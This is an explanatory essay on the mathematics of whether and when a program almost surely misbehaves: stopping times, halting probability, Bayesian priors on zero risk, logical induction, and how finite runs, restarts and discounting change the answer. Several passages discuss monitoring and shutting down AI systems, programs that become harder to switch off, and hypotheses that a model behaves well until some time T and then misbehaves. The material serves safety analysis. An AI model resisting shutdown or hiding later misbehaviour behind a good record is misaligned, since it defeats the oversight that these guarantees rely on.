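
People who want to prevent a disaster often ask when it will be too late. They may mean the first moment when harm becomes certain, or the last moment when intervention would still help.

Suppose a fault puts an order to delete the only good copy into the backup program's queue. Each night the order takes effect with probability 1/10, and until then anyone can cancel it. Once the order is in the queue, if nobody intervenes, deletion will eventually happen with probability 1, because the chance that the order is still waiting after k nights is 0.9ᵏ, which tends to 0. Anyone who reads the queue and knows these odds can tell when that moment of entry has arrived. This makes it a *stopping time*, a random time whose arrival an observer can recognise from what has happened so far.

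The last chance to cancel comes on the evening before the deletion. That evening looks exactly like the evenings before it, and there is still a 90% chance that the deletion won't happen that night. The engineers find out only the next morning that it was the last chance. That evening is therefore not a stopping time, although it would be if the order specified a date.

If chances to intervene can disappear and return, nobody may ever know which was the last. Similarly, the two-urn program almost surely draws two black balls together only finitely often, but after each time it might do so again, so no observer can be certain that the latest time was the last.

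A rule for intervening can therefore respond as soon as harm is certain, but it cannot in general wait for the last moment when help is possible. Banerjee and Raju (2026) prove in *CENTRY* that the regulator in their proposed system for monitoring and regulating AI meets a condition of this kind, because it chooses each action using only what it has observed so far.

It can be hard to recognise that harm is certain, as with the program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture. Harm with probability one is also a weaker condition than what Alpern and Schneider call "irremediable", which means that no continuation can comply. The order in the queue could in theory wait for ever, so its arrival does not make the run irremediable, even though the probability of its waiting for ever is zero.

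### A bound at each time and a bound on ever

A limit on the chance of misbehaving at each step is a much weaker guarantee than a limit on the chance of ever misbehaving. Banerjee and Raju prove results of both kinds.

Banerjee and Raju's system estimates risk ratings between 0 and 1 for an AI's data, hardware and model, and each rating has a limit. Let V be the sum of the squares of the amounts by which the ratings exceed their limits. Banerjee and Raju assume that, whatever has happened so far, the expected value of V at the next step is at most (1 − α)V + ε. After many steps, the expected value of V is then at most about ε/α. Since V is never negative, the chance that it is η or more at any given late step is at most about ε/(αη). For example, V is at least 0.01 if one rating is 0.1 above its limit. If α is 0.1 and ε is 0.00001, the chance that V is that large at any given late step is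 at most about 1%.

This does not bound the chance of such an excess *ever* occurring. Suppose that at each step, independently, there is a 0.1% chance that one rating is 0.1 above its limit, and otherwise no rating exceeds its limit. The expected value of V at the next step is always 0.00001, so the assumption holds. But these probabilities sum to infinity, so by the second Borel–Cantelli lemma the system almost surely exceeds a limit infinitely often.

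Banerjee and Raju also consider errors ε that vary over time and have a finite expected sum. Then V almost surely tends to zero, but they point out that violations can continue forever. For example, if a rating exceeds its limit by 0.1/n at step n, the excess tends to zero, but the rating violates the limit at every step.

Adding up the chances of exceeding a limit at each step gives a bound on the chance of ever exceeding one over a fixed number of steps. To keep the total to 1% over 1,000 steps, the chance of exceeding each of the three limits at each step must be at most one in 300,000. This theorem covers the true risks as well as the estimates if the system's estimated chances of violation are accurate enough and the regulator can keep them low enough. Renewing the guarantee every 1,000 steps does not extend it to an endless run, because a 1% chance in each period can add up to certainty.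 Certificates based on Ville's inequality cover endless runs.

### Whether anyone can specify the set

Deleting a file is easy to define, but harming humanity is not. A proof does not always require the exact set of undesired runs, however. To prove that a program almost surely misbehaves, it is enough to prove that it almost surely does one particular undesirable thing. To prove that it probably never misbehaves, it is enough to define a larger set that includes everything undesirable and prove that the program probably never does anything in that set.

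Ellen and Landry count an AI as misaligned if its continued existence, in some modified form, eventually changes the world's conditions beyond what existing humans could survive. They predict this outcome in their substrate-needs argument. Ellen presented this definition as a minimal threshold that would make a proof possible without a full account of human values.

A critic replied that this was still an English sentence with no connection to mathematical objects. Another objection was that the definition did not match what people mean by a bad outcome. An AI could cause a catastrophe and cease to exist within a year, while an Earth that became uninhabitable only after a trillion years might be an acceptable result. Ellen agreed with both examples, but said his concern was extinction that nobody could prevent. Adding Landry's estimate of 500 years as a deadline would answer the trillion-year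 objection. It would also change what has to be proved, because a probability that tends to one over endless time may still be tiny after 500 years.

*What is Harm?* (Young, 2025) argues that no specification of harm can be complete. It finds that a list of harmful states, a method for predicting harm, and a system of rules each rely on some prior understanding of what harm is. It then uses information theory, where the entropy H(O) measures the uncertainty about whether outcomes are truly harmful, and the mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty a specification removes. Its theorem is that I(O; I) is always less than H(O), so some uncertainty always remains.

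The proof sketch assumes that true harm contains information the specification lacks because it lies outside the specification, but this does not follow. If a manager lists ten files that a program must never delete, and an engineer copies the list into the program, the program has all the information on the list even though the manager wrote it elsewhere. Young's further claims, such as that no finite learning process can fully capture an ambiguous concept, are conjectures.

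His examples are more persuasive than the theorem. Doctors with limited resources may have to choose between treating five people with moderate injuries and one person with severe injuries, and people disagree about which choice does less harm. But if there is no right answer, the theorem's assumption that every outcome has a true classification is false. Designers could treat every disputed outcome as undesired, but then both choices would count as misbehaviour.

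A 2026 essay argues that unprecedented catastrophes have no canonical probability, meaning one on which all reasonable scientific frameworks converge as evidence comes in. Observations of orbits can settle the chance of an asteroid strike because astronomers agree on how asteroids move. But if one theory predicts disaster from AI and another predicts safety, and both fit everything seen so far equally well, the evidence gives no reason to favour either. A critic answered that the theories rest on claims about algorithms, economics and politics that people can test now. The essayist replied that the two sides dispute the causal mechanism itself, and recommended that they agree in advance which earlier events would count as evidence. The essay's argument seems right when two theories make the same predictions about earlier events, but rival theories about AI often make different ones.

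The essay also examines definitions such as "permanent loss of humanity's potential". This has the form F G, because it means that from some time on, humanity never recovers. No computer program can classify every case correctly after observing only a finite part of the run, since a recovery might still follow. Different people will therefore choose different approximations and calculate the probabilities of different events. But an event can have a definite probability even if no finite observation settles whether it occurs. For example, the one-urn program draws infinitely many black balls with probability one, although no finite number of draws can confirm that it does.

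### Definitions that make the answer trivial

If the undesired set contains every run, every program misbehaves. Less extreme definitions can have nearly the same effect. *Probability II* gives the example of a monkey that hits keys at random for ever. With 50 keys, a given block of six keystrokes spells "banana" with probability 1/50⁶, or one in 15.6 billion. The chance that the word has not appeared falls from about 53% after ten billion blocks to 0.17% after a hundred billion. The same reasoning applies to any finite text, so a program that prints random characters for ever almost surely prints every possible threat, libel and computer virus. If printing any of these counts as misbehaviour, the program almost surely misbehaves.

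Leaving out the cause of an event can also make a definition too broad. The Sun is slowly growing brighter and will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, whether or not anybody builds AI. If a run counted as undesired whenever humans could no longer survive on Earth, every program that ran for long enough would count as misbehaving, whatever it did. Ellen and Landry avoid this by requiring that the AI's existence bring the change about. Applying their definition means comparing what happens with what would have happened without the AI, which a record of the actual run does not show.

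Requirements can also conflict. Suppose an office forbids its backup program from deleting the last copy of any file, and a privacy law requires it to erase all copies of clients' files after ten years. Any program that holds such files and runs for more than ten years must break one of these rules, however well designed it is and whether or not it uses randomness.

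## Where the probability comes from

Without randomness, and with its input fixed, the backup program has only one possible run. If it deletes the only good copy on night 40, P(τ ≤ n) is zero up to night 39 and one from night 40 onwards. If it never deletes the copy, P(τ ≤ n) is always zero. The limit is either zero or one, so "the probability tends to one" means only that the program misbehaves at some point.

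A probability strictly between zero and one must come from another source. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives two reasons why someone who knows a program's code can still be uncertain about its output. They may not have seen the input, or they may not have worked out what the program does with it. The program may also make random choices, or an observer may not know which program is running. The limit of P(τ ≤ n) means something different in each case.

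### Chance in the world

If the program tosses coins as it runs, the limit is a frequency. It is roughly the share of many independent copies that would misbehave at some point if left running forever. The limit had the same meaning for the programs that draw balls from urns.

Random inputs work the same way, but how often they arrive matters. Suppose one file in a million contains a pattern that makes the backup program delete everything. If the office gives the program one random file on the first day and nothing afterwards, the chance that the program ever misbehaves is one in a million, however long it runs. If the office adds a new random file every night, the program almost surely misbehaves eventually, after a million nights on average.

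Hardware faults also bring in chance. Even a provably safe program almost surely misbehaves on a machine of fixed size with constant noise.

Most programs that seem to toss coins use a pseudorandom generator, which calculates the tosses from a starting number called the seed. The seed determines the whole run, so all of the probability comes from the choice of seed. Suppose a program tosses coins forever and misbehaves if it ever gets 100 heads in a row. With real coins, it almost surely misbehaves eventually. But a generator with 64 bits of memory has only 2⁶⁴ states, so it can produce at most 2⁶⁴ of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 tosses, or about one in 69 billion. A run of 100 heads is probably not among them.

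### Inputs chosen by an opponent

Inputs chosen by an opponent may not follow any known probabilities, but one can still define the worst case. A *strategy* is a rule for picking each input based on what has happened so far. Each strategy gives some chance of misbehaviour by step n, and the worst case is the least upper bound of these chances over all strategies. As n grows, this bound approaches the least upper bound, over all strategies, of the chance of *ever* misbehaving.

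If neither the program nor the opponent uses chance, this number is again zero or one, and it is one if at least one sequence of inputs leads to misbehaviour. Even if only one file in a million is dangerous, an opponent who knows the pattern will send one on the first night.

Randomness inside the program can help if the opponent can't predict it. Suppose the program deletes everything when it receives a secret four-digit code, and the opponent can try one code a night. If the code never changes, trying all the codes in order succeeds within 10,000 nights. If the program draws a new random code every night, each attempt has a 1/10,000 chance, so an opponent who keeps trying almost surely succeeds. But if the program also makes the code one digit longer each night, the chances add up to at most

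1/10,000 + 1/100,000 + 1/1,000,000 + ⋯ = 1/9,000,

and no strategy can do better than that. In all three cases an opponent who never tries a code never succeeds, so a claim that such a program "almost surely misbehaves" has to specify whether it means under every strategy or only under the worst one.

### A program drawn at random

People sometimes make claims about programs in general, which suggests drawing the program at random. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a standard way to do this. It uses a programming language in which no complete program is the beginning of another. Each bit is chosen by a fair coin toss until the bits form a complete program, so a given program of L bits has probability 1/2ᴸ. Chaitin's *halting probability*, written Ω (omega), is the sum of these probabilities over all the programs that halt.

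If every program deletes the only good copy when it would have halted, then Ω, the probability that a random program halts, is also the probability that a random program ever misbehaves. Ω is more than zero because some programs halt, and less than one because others loop forever, so a random program does not almost surely misbehave. For example, if the shortest endless loop takes 20 bits, Ω is at most 1 − 1/2²⁰.

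The value of Ω depends on the language. The share of programs up to n bits long that halt does not give a language-independent alternative, because in a large class of languages this share does not approach a limit as n grows. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) prove this in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* for languages in which the shortest program for any output is at most a fixed number of bits longer than in any other language. They first show that if a computer produces one guess of the share for each n, the error in its guesses eventually stays above some fixed positive number. But a computer can produce guesses that keep returning close to every number between zero and one. If the true shares had a limit, the error in these guesses would repeatedly fall below that fixed number, contradicting the first result.

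Because Ω is below one, the longer a random program runs without misbehaving, the more likely it is that it never will. The probability that it has not misbehaved after n steps falls towards 1 − Ω, which is positive, while the probability that it first misbehaves after step n falls towards zero. These limits don't determine how long to wait in practice.

### Do most programs stop quickly or never halt?

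Calude and Stay, in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, give an answer that a computer can calculate. They consider random programs of a fixed length, but they also draw the running time at random, from a distribution chosen in advance. Their crucial assumption is that this distribution is computable. If ρ(i) is the probability of time i, then the chance that a program still running at time T will ever halt is at most

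ρ(T) + ρ(T + 1) + ρ(T + 2) + ⋯.

A computer can calculate how fast this sum shrinks, so for any k it can find a T for which the chance is below 1/2ᵏ.

In the main example, ρ(i) is proportional to 1/2ⁱ divided by the running time of the i-th program, or zero if that program never halts. Any T greater than k plus a constant is then enough. For example, waiting 20 steps plus the constant brings the chance below one in a million. The constant depends on the machine but not on the program or its length. Many halting programs take far longer, such as one that counts to a large enough number. The bound is so short because the assumed distribution makes long running times extremely unlikely, and it implies nothing about how long real programs take.

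Calude and Stay defend the assumption partly by showing that long halting times are rare. If a program of N bits halts at time t, then the program and a step counter together describe t. A time far beyond 2²ᴺ can therefore be a halting time only if it has an unusually short description, and few numbers do. A simpler argument is that there are only 2ᴺ programs of N bits, so they can halt at no more than 2ᴺ different times. But this does not make late halting improbable, because a program could still be likely to halt at one of the few late halting times.

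They also warn that the result depends on the choice of machine, and that the waiting times in this second argument are far too long to be practical. For example, a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture is 3,484 bits long on one natural machine, and the threshold for a program of that length is more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ steps.

D'Abramo's *Asymptotic behavior and halting probability of Turing Machines* (2006) used Bayes' theorem to argue for a similar conclusion. By his calculation, a k-bit program that ever halts will almost certainly halt within about 2ᵏ⁺⁵¹ steps. He noticed an exception, a short program that reads a number n, counts to roughly 2ⁿ⁺¹ and stops, but set it aside because anyone who reads the code can see when it will halt.

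However, such programs are too common to ignore. Suppose the instruction "read the remaining bits as a number n, count to 2ⁿ and stop" takes 30 bits. About one in a billion long programs then begins with this instruction, and nearly all of these break the limit, but D'Abramo's formula allows at most about one exception in 10¹⁵.

Bienvenu and colleagues found how long one has to wait when only the program is random. The *busy beaver* function BB(k) is the longest time that any halting program of up to k bits takes to halt. Among all programs up to some length, the share that are still running but will later halt falls to 1/2ᵏ after about BB(k) steps, give or take a correction to k that grows only logarithmically. No computable function grows as fast as BB. If one did, we could solve the halting problem by running each program for the time it gives and concluding that any program still running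 never halts. So no computable function gives a long enough wait for every k.

### Uncertainty about a fixed risk

Now suppose the program is in front of us and has the same risk p at every step, but we don't know p. A *prior* is a probability distribution that represents our beliefs before we see the program run. With a uniform prior, which treats all values of p between zero and one alike, the probability of surviving n steps is

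∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1).

This is the same as for the program with one urn, so the per-step risks are the same too, and the program almost surely misbehaves.

Laplace used this prior to estimate the probability that the sun would rise the next day. He believed it had risen on 1,826,213 days since the creation, and put the chance that it would not rise at one in 1,826,215. Under the same prior, the sun has only about an even chance of rising every day for another 1.8 million days, and zero probability of doing so forever.

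Hutter explains the difficulty in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007). The uniform prior looks neutral, but it gives zero probability to the hypothesis that p is exactly zero, and so makes it certain from the start that the program will eventually misbehave. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior by how well it predicted the evidence, so the probability that the program never misbehaves stays at zero however long it behaves well.

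Changing the scale does not help. If the prior is uniform for the square root of p instead of p, the probability of surviving 100 steps rises from 1% to about 9%, but it still tends to zero as the run gets longer. The only remedy within this model is to give some positive weight w to a risk of exactly zero. If we spread the remaining 1 − w uniformly, then

P(τ > n) = w + (1 − w)/(n + 1),

which tends to w. The chance of ever misbehaving is 1 − w. Spreading the remaining weight in some other way over positive risks changes the speed but not the limit, because any constant positive risk leads to misbehaviour eventually.

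Each good step now raises the probability that the risk is zero. After n good steps, that probability is w(n + 1)/(wn + 1), where w is the probability before any steps. It reaches 99% after 98 good steps if w is 1/2, and after 9,800 if w is 1%.

The number 1 − w is a *credence*, or degree of belief. It is not the frequency of misbehavior in repeated runs of this program, because almost surely every run misbehaves if p is positive and none does if p is zero. Two people who agree about all the evidence so far may still have different values of w, and so disagree about the limit. They would then be arguing about why the risk might be exactly zero, for example because the program has no instruction to delete anything.

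*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) recommends giving every possible hypothesis a positive prior. That can't work if every number between zero and one counts as a separate hypothesis about p, since at most countably many hypotheses can have positive priors. One has to choose which ones do, and a risk of exactly zero is an obvious candidate.

### Rules that hold until time T

The online question about gravity and alignment that Herd answered raises a different kind of uncertainty. For every future year, there is a theory in which gravity stops working that year, but there is only one in which it works for ever. We may prefer that theory because it is the simplest. But the questioner argued that simplicity is no guide to what a language model will do, because training can give it complicated rules that nobody intended. They added that infinitely many rules of the form "behave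 well until time T" would pass every test.

The argument counts the bad hypotheses, but their number matters less than their weight. Let w be the weight on "never misbehaves", and let u(T) be the weight on "behaves well before step T, then misbehaves". The weights are probabilities of hypotheses that exclude one another, so

w + u(1) + u(2) + u(3) + ⋯ ≤ 1.

However many values of T there are, at most 100 of them can have a weight of 1% or more. Good behaviour up to step n rules out every hypothesis with T ≤ n. The weight left on later misbehaviour is

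S(n) = u(n + 1) + u(n + 2) + ⋯,

which tends to zero, because it is what remains of a finite sum. If these are the only hypotheses, the credence in later misbehaviour is S(n)/(w + S(n)). As long as w is positive, this tends to zero too.

For example, if w is 1% and u(T) is 0.99/(T(T + 1)), then S(n) is 0.99/(n + 1). The credence in eventual misbehaviour is 99% at the start, 50% after 98 good steps and about 0.01% after a million.

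Within ordinary probability theory, one cannot resist this by insisting that all values of T are equally likely, because no such distribution exists, as Calude and Stay also note when they choose their running times. If each T has the same positive weight, the total is infinite, and if each has weight zero, the total is zero. Some philosophers allow infinitely many zeros to add up to a positive total. On that view, a good record would never reduce the credence in later misbehaviour, but P(τ ≤ n) would also be zero for every n, so it could not tend to one.

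The questioner's worry is still partly justified, because behaviour up to step n can rule out hypotheses but cannot change the relative weights of those that remain. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter compares the hypothesis that all emeralds are green with the hypothesis that those found until 2020 are green and the rest are blue. Any number of green emeralds found before 2020 supports both equally.

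This matters when there is reason to suspect a particular T. Suppose the backup program will get permission to delete files at step 1,000. We assign 50% to it never misbehaving and 10% to it first misbehaving at step 1,000, and spread the other 40% over earlier steps. After 999 good steps, our credence that it misbehaves at the next one has risen from 10% to 10/60, or about 17%. To bring it down, we need evidence other than past behaviour, such as a proof about the code.

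### Why the credence can fall so slowly

The example with u(T) = 0.99/(T(T + 1)) gives a definite timetable, but other reasonable weights give none. Hutter recommends weighting each hypothesis according to its complexity. For a number T, let K(T) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints T, in a language where no program is the beginning of another. The weight 2^(−K(T)) is the chance that coin tosses spell out that shortest program, so the sum of the weights over all T is at most one, for the same reason that Ω is.

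Such weights give very large numbers a surprising amount of credence if they are easy to describe. Suppose u(T) is at least some constant c times 2^(−K(T)), and suppose a computer could calculate a sequence r(1), r(2), r(3) and so on that tends to zero and never falls below S(n). This leads to a contradiction:

1. For any k, the computer can find the first step n at which r(n) is below 1/2ᵏ. So S(n) is below 1/2ᵏ too.
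2. Let T = n + 1. Anyone can describe T by giving k and the fixed procedure for finding n. The procedure takes a constant number of bits, and k takes at most about log₂k + 2 log₂log₂k.
3. So u(T) is at least some constant divided by k(log₂k)². When k is large, this is far more than 1/2ᵏ.
4. But u(T) is one of the terms of S(n), so it cannot be larger than S(n).

S(n) therefore falls more slowly than any computable rate. The credence in later misbehaviour is at least S(n), so it also falls more slowly than any computable rate. It still tends to zero, but there is no general way to calculate in advance how long a good record must be to bring it below a given level. The busy beaver result for random programs has a similar explanation, since short programs can also run for an extremely long time before they halt.

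Hutter also calculates the probability that such an observer assigns to misbehaviour at the next step after n good ones. It is about 2^(−K(n)), which is at most 1/n for most n but jumps when n has a short description. The observer would therefore worry more about day 2²⁰ than about a typical day near it. Hutter finds this odd but not absurd, and mentions the software failures people expected on 1 January 2000. The risks have a finite sum despite these jumps, so the observer is not certain that misbehaviour will ever occur.

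### Credence about logical facts

Suppose now that we know both the code and the input. The backup program calculates the 87,653rd decimal digit of π and deletes the only good copy if the digit is 7. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit might reasonably put the chance of a deletion at 10%. Calculating it would change that to 0% or 100%, without any experiment.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow such a credence. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Any true statement about the digit follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so it must be at least as probable as the axioms. The theory in effect assumes that people have already drawn every conclusion from what they know.

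Garrabrant and colleagues designed an algorithm, called a *logical inductor*, for reasoners who have not worked out all the logical consequences of what they know. It assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises these probabilities daily, while a slower process works through the proofs. Each probability serves as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true. The algorithm must set prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such an algorithm exists and that its price for each statement converges to a limit.

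"Logical Induction" proves several theorems about programs that halt, and these apply equally to programs that misbehave. If a computer can efficiently write out a list of programs that all eventually misbehave, the algorithm's credence on day n that the n-th program will misbehave tends to one, even if the programs take far longer than n days to do so. If the axioms can prove that no program on such a list ever misbehaves, the credence tends to zero.

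A program can be one that never misbehaves even though the axioms cannot prove it. Suppose the backup program searches through all proofs from the standard axioms of arithmetic and deletes the copy if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If the axioms are consistent, it never finds one. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency, so they cannot prove that the program will never delete the copy.

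The credence that such a program *ever* misbehaves tends to a number above zero. Suppose a trader starts with one dollar and buys a share in "this program misbehaves at some point" when the price falls below 1/2, another when it falls below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. All these shares together cost less than a dollar. If the price tended to zero, the trader would end up with an unlimited number of them. Since no proof ever shows that the shares are worthless, their possible value would grow without limit, which the rules for setting prices don't allow.

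Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the algorithm's credence on day n that the program misbehaves within f(n) steps tends to zero as n increases.

For any fixed m, running the program for m steps proves that it has not misbehaved by then, so the algorithm's final credence in "misbehaves by step m" is zero. Yet its final credence in "misbehaves at some step" is positive. This could not happen with ordinary probabilities of runs, because the probability of misbehaving by step m tends to the probability of ever misbehaving as m grows. It can happen here because the algorithm assigns credences to statements and allows for every interpretation that the axioms do not rule out. Some of these interpretations contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones, and the program misbehaves at a step numbered by one of them, a step no real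 run ever reaches.

One can therefore have a positive credence in eventual misbehaviour without expecting it at any actual step. The theorems also give little help on any particular day. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and the known bounds on how quickly its credences improve are poor. One could even replace all its credences on day 23 with nonsense, and it would still satisfy the definition it was designed to meet.

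## How the answer changes when the run can end

Herd was not alarmed that misbehaviour was certain to happen eventually, because it might take longer to arrive than the universe will last. A more everyday version of his answer is that every real run ends. Offices replace their software, companies close, and engineers can build a system to halt after a fixed number of steps. If the backup program has a one-in-a-million chance each night of deleting the only good copy, and the office retires it after ten years, the chance of a deletion is about 0.4%. On this view, the limit of P(τ ≤ n) describes an endless run that nobody will carry out.

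### Four ways a run can end

Let T be the last step of the run, or infinity if the run never ends. T is a stopping time if, for every n, the first n steps determine whether T = n. In this section, τ is the step at which the program would first misbehave if nobody stopped it, so the actual run misbehaves if τ is finite and no later than T.

Suppose the risk of misbehaviour at every step is h > 0, whatever has happened before. If nothing ends the run, the program almost surely misbehaves eventually. If the run ends after N steps, the chance of misbehaviour is 1 − (1 − h)ᴺ.

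Now suppose that after each safe step the run ends with probability q, for a reason unrelated to the program, such as the office closing down. Let x be the chance that the program misbehaves before the end. It misbehaves at the next step with probability h. With probability (1 − h)(1 − q) it gets through that step and carries on, and is then in the same position as before. So

x = h + (1 − h)(1 − q)x,

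which gives

x = h/(h + (1 − h)q).

If h is one in a million and q is one in a thousand, x is about 0.1%. The run has no fixed cap, and about one run in a thousand would last more than 6,900 steps.

The run may also end because of something the program does, such as finishing its work. A single formula covers this case and the others. The program takes step n only if it has neither misbehaved nor stopped earlier, and the first n − 1 steps settle whether that is so. If it does take step n, it misbehaves there with probability h. Adding up over all steps gives

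P(τ ≤ T and τ is finite) = h × (average number of steps taken).

| What ends the run | Chance of misbehaving first | Example with h = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 100% |
| A limit of N steps | 1 − (1 − h)ᴺ | 0.1% if N = 1,000 |
| An unrelated event, with probability q after each safe step | h/(h + (1 − h)q) | 0.1% if q = 1/1,000 |
| The program's own behaviour | h × average number of steps | 0.1% if it stops after 1,000 steps on average |

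But the chance of ending must not shrink too quickly. Suppose a program becomes harder to switch off the longer people depend on it, so that the chance of ending after step n is only 1/(n + 1)². These chances have a finite sum, as the risks of the two-urn program do, and with probability 1/2 nothing would ever end the run. A fixed risk h, however small, then makes the chance of misbehaviour at least 1/2.

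### Stopping in time

The ideal rule would stop the program just before it misbehaves, at T = τ − 1. This T is not a stopping time, because whether T = n depends on what happens at step n + 1. The formula above also shows this, since any rule that lets the program take a step leaves at least a chance h of misbehavior.

A rule can do better only if the risk varies and something visible varies with it. Suppose the backup program has a one-in-a-million chance each night of suddenly deleting the only good copy. Each night, there is also a nine-in-a-million chance that a disk develops a fault, which leads to a deletion the next night unless somebody stops the program. The staff notice 90% of these faults, and when they notice one, they retire the program for good. Out of every 100 incidents, ten are sudden deletions and 90 are faults, of which the staff miss nine. The chance that the program ever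 deletes the copy is therefore 19%, compared with 100% if nobody ever stopped it. Better monitoring could reduce this to 10% but no further, because the sudden deletions give no warning.

If the staff repair the disk and let the program carry on, a deletion is certain again. The average wait rises from about 100,000 nights to about 526,000.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests monitoring an AI system for signs that the model of the world behind its safety proof is inaccurate, and disabling the system if such signs appear. It notes that stopping is not always safe. Switching off a self-driving car's controller on the road could cause a crash, so a trustworthy backup system has to bring the car to a safe state first. The risk calculation must then include the backup's own risk, and the alarm must come early enough for the backup to act.

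Finishing the job is usually a better reason to stop than an alarm. *AI Harness* (Zhong and Zhu, 2026) studies the software layer that checks a language model's proposed actions before they take effect. It shows that if some measure of the remaining work starts at W and falls by at least δ on average at each step, the average number of steps to finish is at most W/δ. With a fixed risk h per step, the chance of misbehaving before the end is then at most hW/δ. If h is one in a million and a program has 500 files to copy, at an average of one every two steps, this bound is again 0.1%.

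Zhong and Zhu also tested what happens when a program can stay safe without finishing. They compared four versions of the layer on the same tasks, counting only the 428 trials of each in which the model's proposals stayed within the assumed range. The full version completed its task in all 428, taking at most two steps for each update the task required. Another version could not see which back-end system was authoritative, so the only action safe in every case was to wait. It broke no rules in its 428 trials but completed no tasks. Such a program looks safe in a short test, but it runs forever unless someone intervenes, so even a tiny fixed risk while it waits would eventually lead to misbehaviour.

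### How long certain misbehaviour takes

A program with a 10⁻⁹ risk of misbehaving per hour is certain to misbehave in an endless run. But the chance is only about 0.009% within ten years, and it takes about 693 million hours, or 79,000 years, to reach 50%. A program with a 50% chance of misbehaving in its first week has the same 100% chance over an endless run.

*Metastable Walking Machines* (Byl and Tedrake, 2009) addresses this problem for walking robots. Many of these robots are certain to fall eventually on ground that varies at random, but some walk for so long that Byl and Tedrake think it misleading to call them unstable. They call them *metastable*, a term from physics, and propose measuring a robot by the average number of steps it takes before falling.

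One of their models is a wheel with eight spokes and no rim, rolling down a slope. On an even slope of 8 degrees, it would roll forever. When the slope between footfalls varied with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees, the wheel eventually lacked the speed to get over the next spoke, but this took about 643,600 steps on average. The average hardly depended on the starting speed, because the effect of how the wheel started soon fades. After that, its risk of failing is nearly constant, at about 1.6 in a million per step.

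An average is less useful when the risk is not constant. Take the backup program that gains or loses one copy each night with equal probability, and almost surely loses them all. Let m be its average wait to have one copy fewer than it has now. It spends one night, and half the time it has then lost a copy. Otherwise it has gained one and must drop by one copy twice, which takes 2m on average. So

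m = 1 + ½ × 2m = 1 + m.

No finite number satisfies this, so the average wait is infinite. Yet a program that starts with ten copies has an even chance of losing them all within about 220 nights. The average is infinite because a few runs last extremely long. About 0.8% still have a copy after a million nights. Anyone deciding whether to use this program for a year needs the chance of failure within a year, which is about 60% and can't be worked out from the limit or the average.

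### Discounting the delay

Another way to take account of delay is to give later harm less weight. Let γ (gamma) be a discount factor between zero and one, so that misbehaviour at step n has weight γⁿ. With constant risk h, the average weight is

E[γ^τ] = hγ + (1 − h)hγ² + (1 − h)²hγ³ + ⋯ = hγ/(1 − γ(1 − h)).

Suppose the chance of a deletion, h, is one in a million per night and the nightly discount factor, γ, is 0.9999, which amounts to a discount of about 3.6% a year. A deletion that is certain to happen eventually then counts for only about 1% as much as a deletion now.

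For the program with even odds, if x is the average weight of dropping by one copy, the reasoning used for the average wait gives x = γ(1 + x²)/2. The relevant solution is x = (1 − √(1 − γ²))/γ, or about 0.986, so losing ten copies has weight x¹⁰, or about 0.87. This is 87 times the weight of failure in the program with constant risk, because failure usually comes much sooner with even odds, even though the average wait is infinite there and only a million nights with constant risk.

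The discounted weight is also the chance that the program misbehaves if the run ends with probability 1 − γ before each step. Discounting for that reason is uncontroversial, since a program that has stopped can't delete anything. Discounting also makes sense for a financial loss, because the office can invest money now to pay for the loss later.

People who believe that suffering or death matters equally whenever it happens would reject any further discount. Many moral philosophers hold this view, as do longtermists, who place great weight on the distant future. At a discount rate of 3.6% a year, a billion deaths in 600 years would count for less than one death today. Anyone who finds that unacceptable can still say that a disaster is unlikely to happen soon, but can't say that it matters less because it happens later.

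### Starting the program again

Ending one run does not end the exposure if somebody starts the program again or runs many copies. If each run misbehaves with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of m runs does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

With p at 0.1%, the chance that at least one run misbehaves passes one half at 693 runs and reaches 99.995% at 10,000. If an office always restarts the program after it ends, the series of runs is effectively one endless run, with each run as a step. Running many copies at once makes misbehavior likely sooner. One program with a risk of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes 79,000 years to reach an even chance of misbehaving, but a million independent copies reach an even chance of at least one misbehaving within 29 days.

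Very strict standards can also have this problem. Daumas and Lester write in *Stochastic Formal Methods* that US aviation rules require the probability of an error during a ten-hour flight to be below 10⁻⁹. If airlines made 100,000 such flights a day, each with an error probability of exactly 10⁻⁹, the chance of at least one error would pass 50% after about 19 years.

Runs of the same program may not be independent, because they share its faults. Suppose p is 0.1% only because there is a 0.1% chance that the code contains a mistake that makes every run misbehave. Then either all runs misbehave or none do, so the chance of ever misbehaving is still 0.1% after a million runs. However the runs depend on each other, the chance that at least one of m runs misbehaves is at least p and at most mp.

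So if each step carries a fixed risk, every run has to end and the total number of steps across all runs of all copies has to stay limited. This is plausible for software that one office uses for ten years, but much less plausible for a kind of program that people intend to keep using indefinitely, in a growing number of copies.

### Guarantees for a limited time

Most safety guarantees for a limited time add up small risks. Zhong and Zhu's proof that a system stays within a safe set of states depends on assumptions about the model's proposals, the sensors and the surroundings. Let εₜ be an upper limit on the chance that one of these assumptions fails at step t, whatever has happened so far. Then the chance of leaving the safe set before step H is at most

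ε₀ + ε₁ + ⋯ + ε_(H−1).

The bound holds even if the failures are not independent. If every εₜ is one in a million, the bound is 0.1% for 1,000 steps but 100% for a million steps, which guarantees nothing. Zhong and Zhu therefore state that a nonzero risk per step does not by itself give a guarantee for an endless run. They also warn that the bound does not cover kinds of failure that the engineers left out of their model, and that a failure rate copied from one experiment is not a justified value for εₜ.

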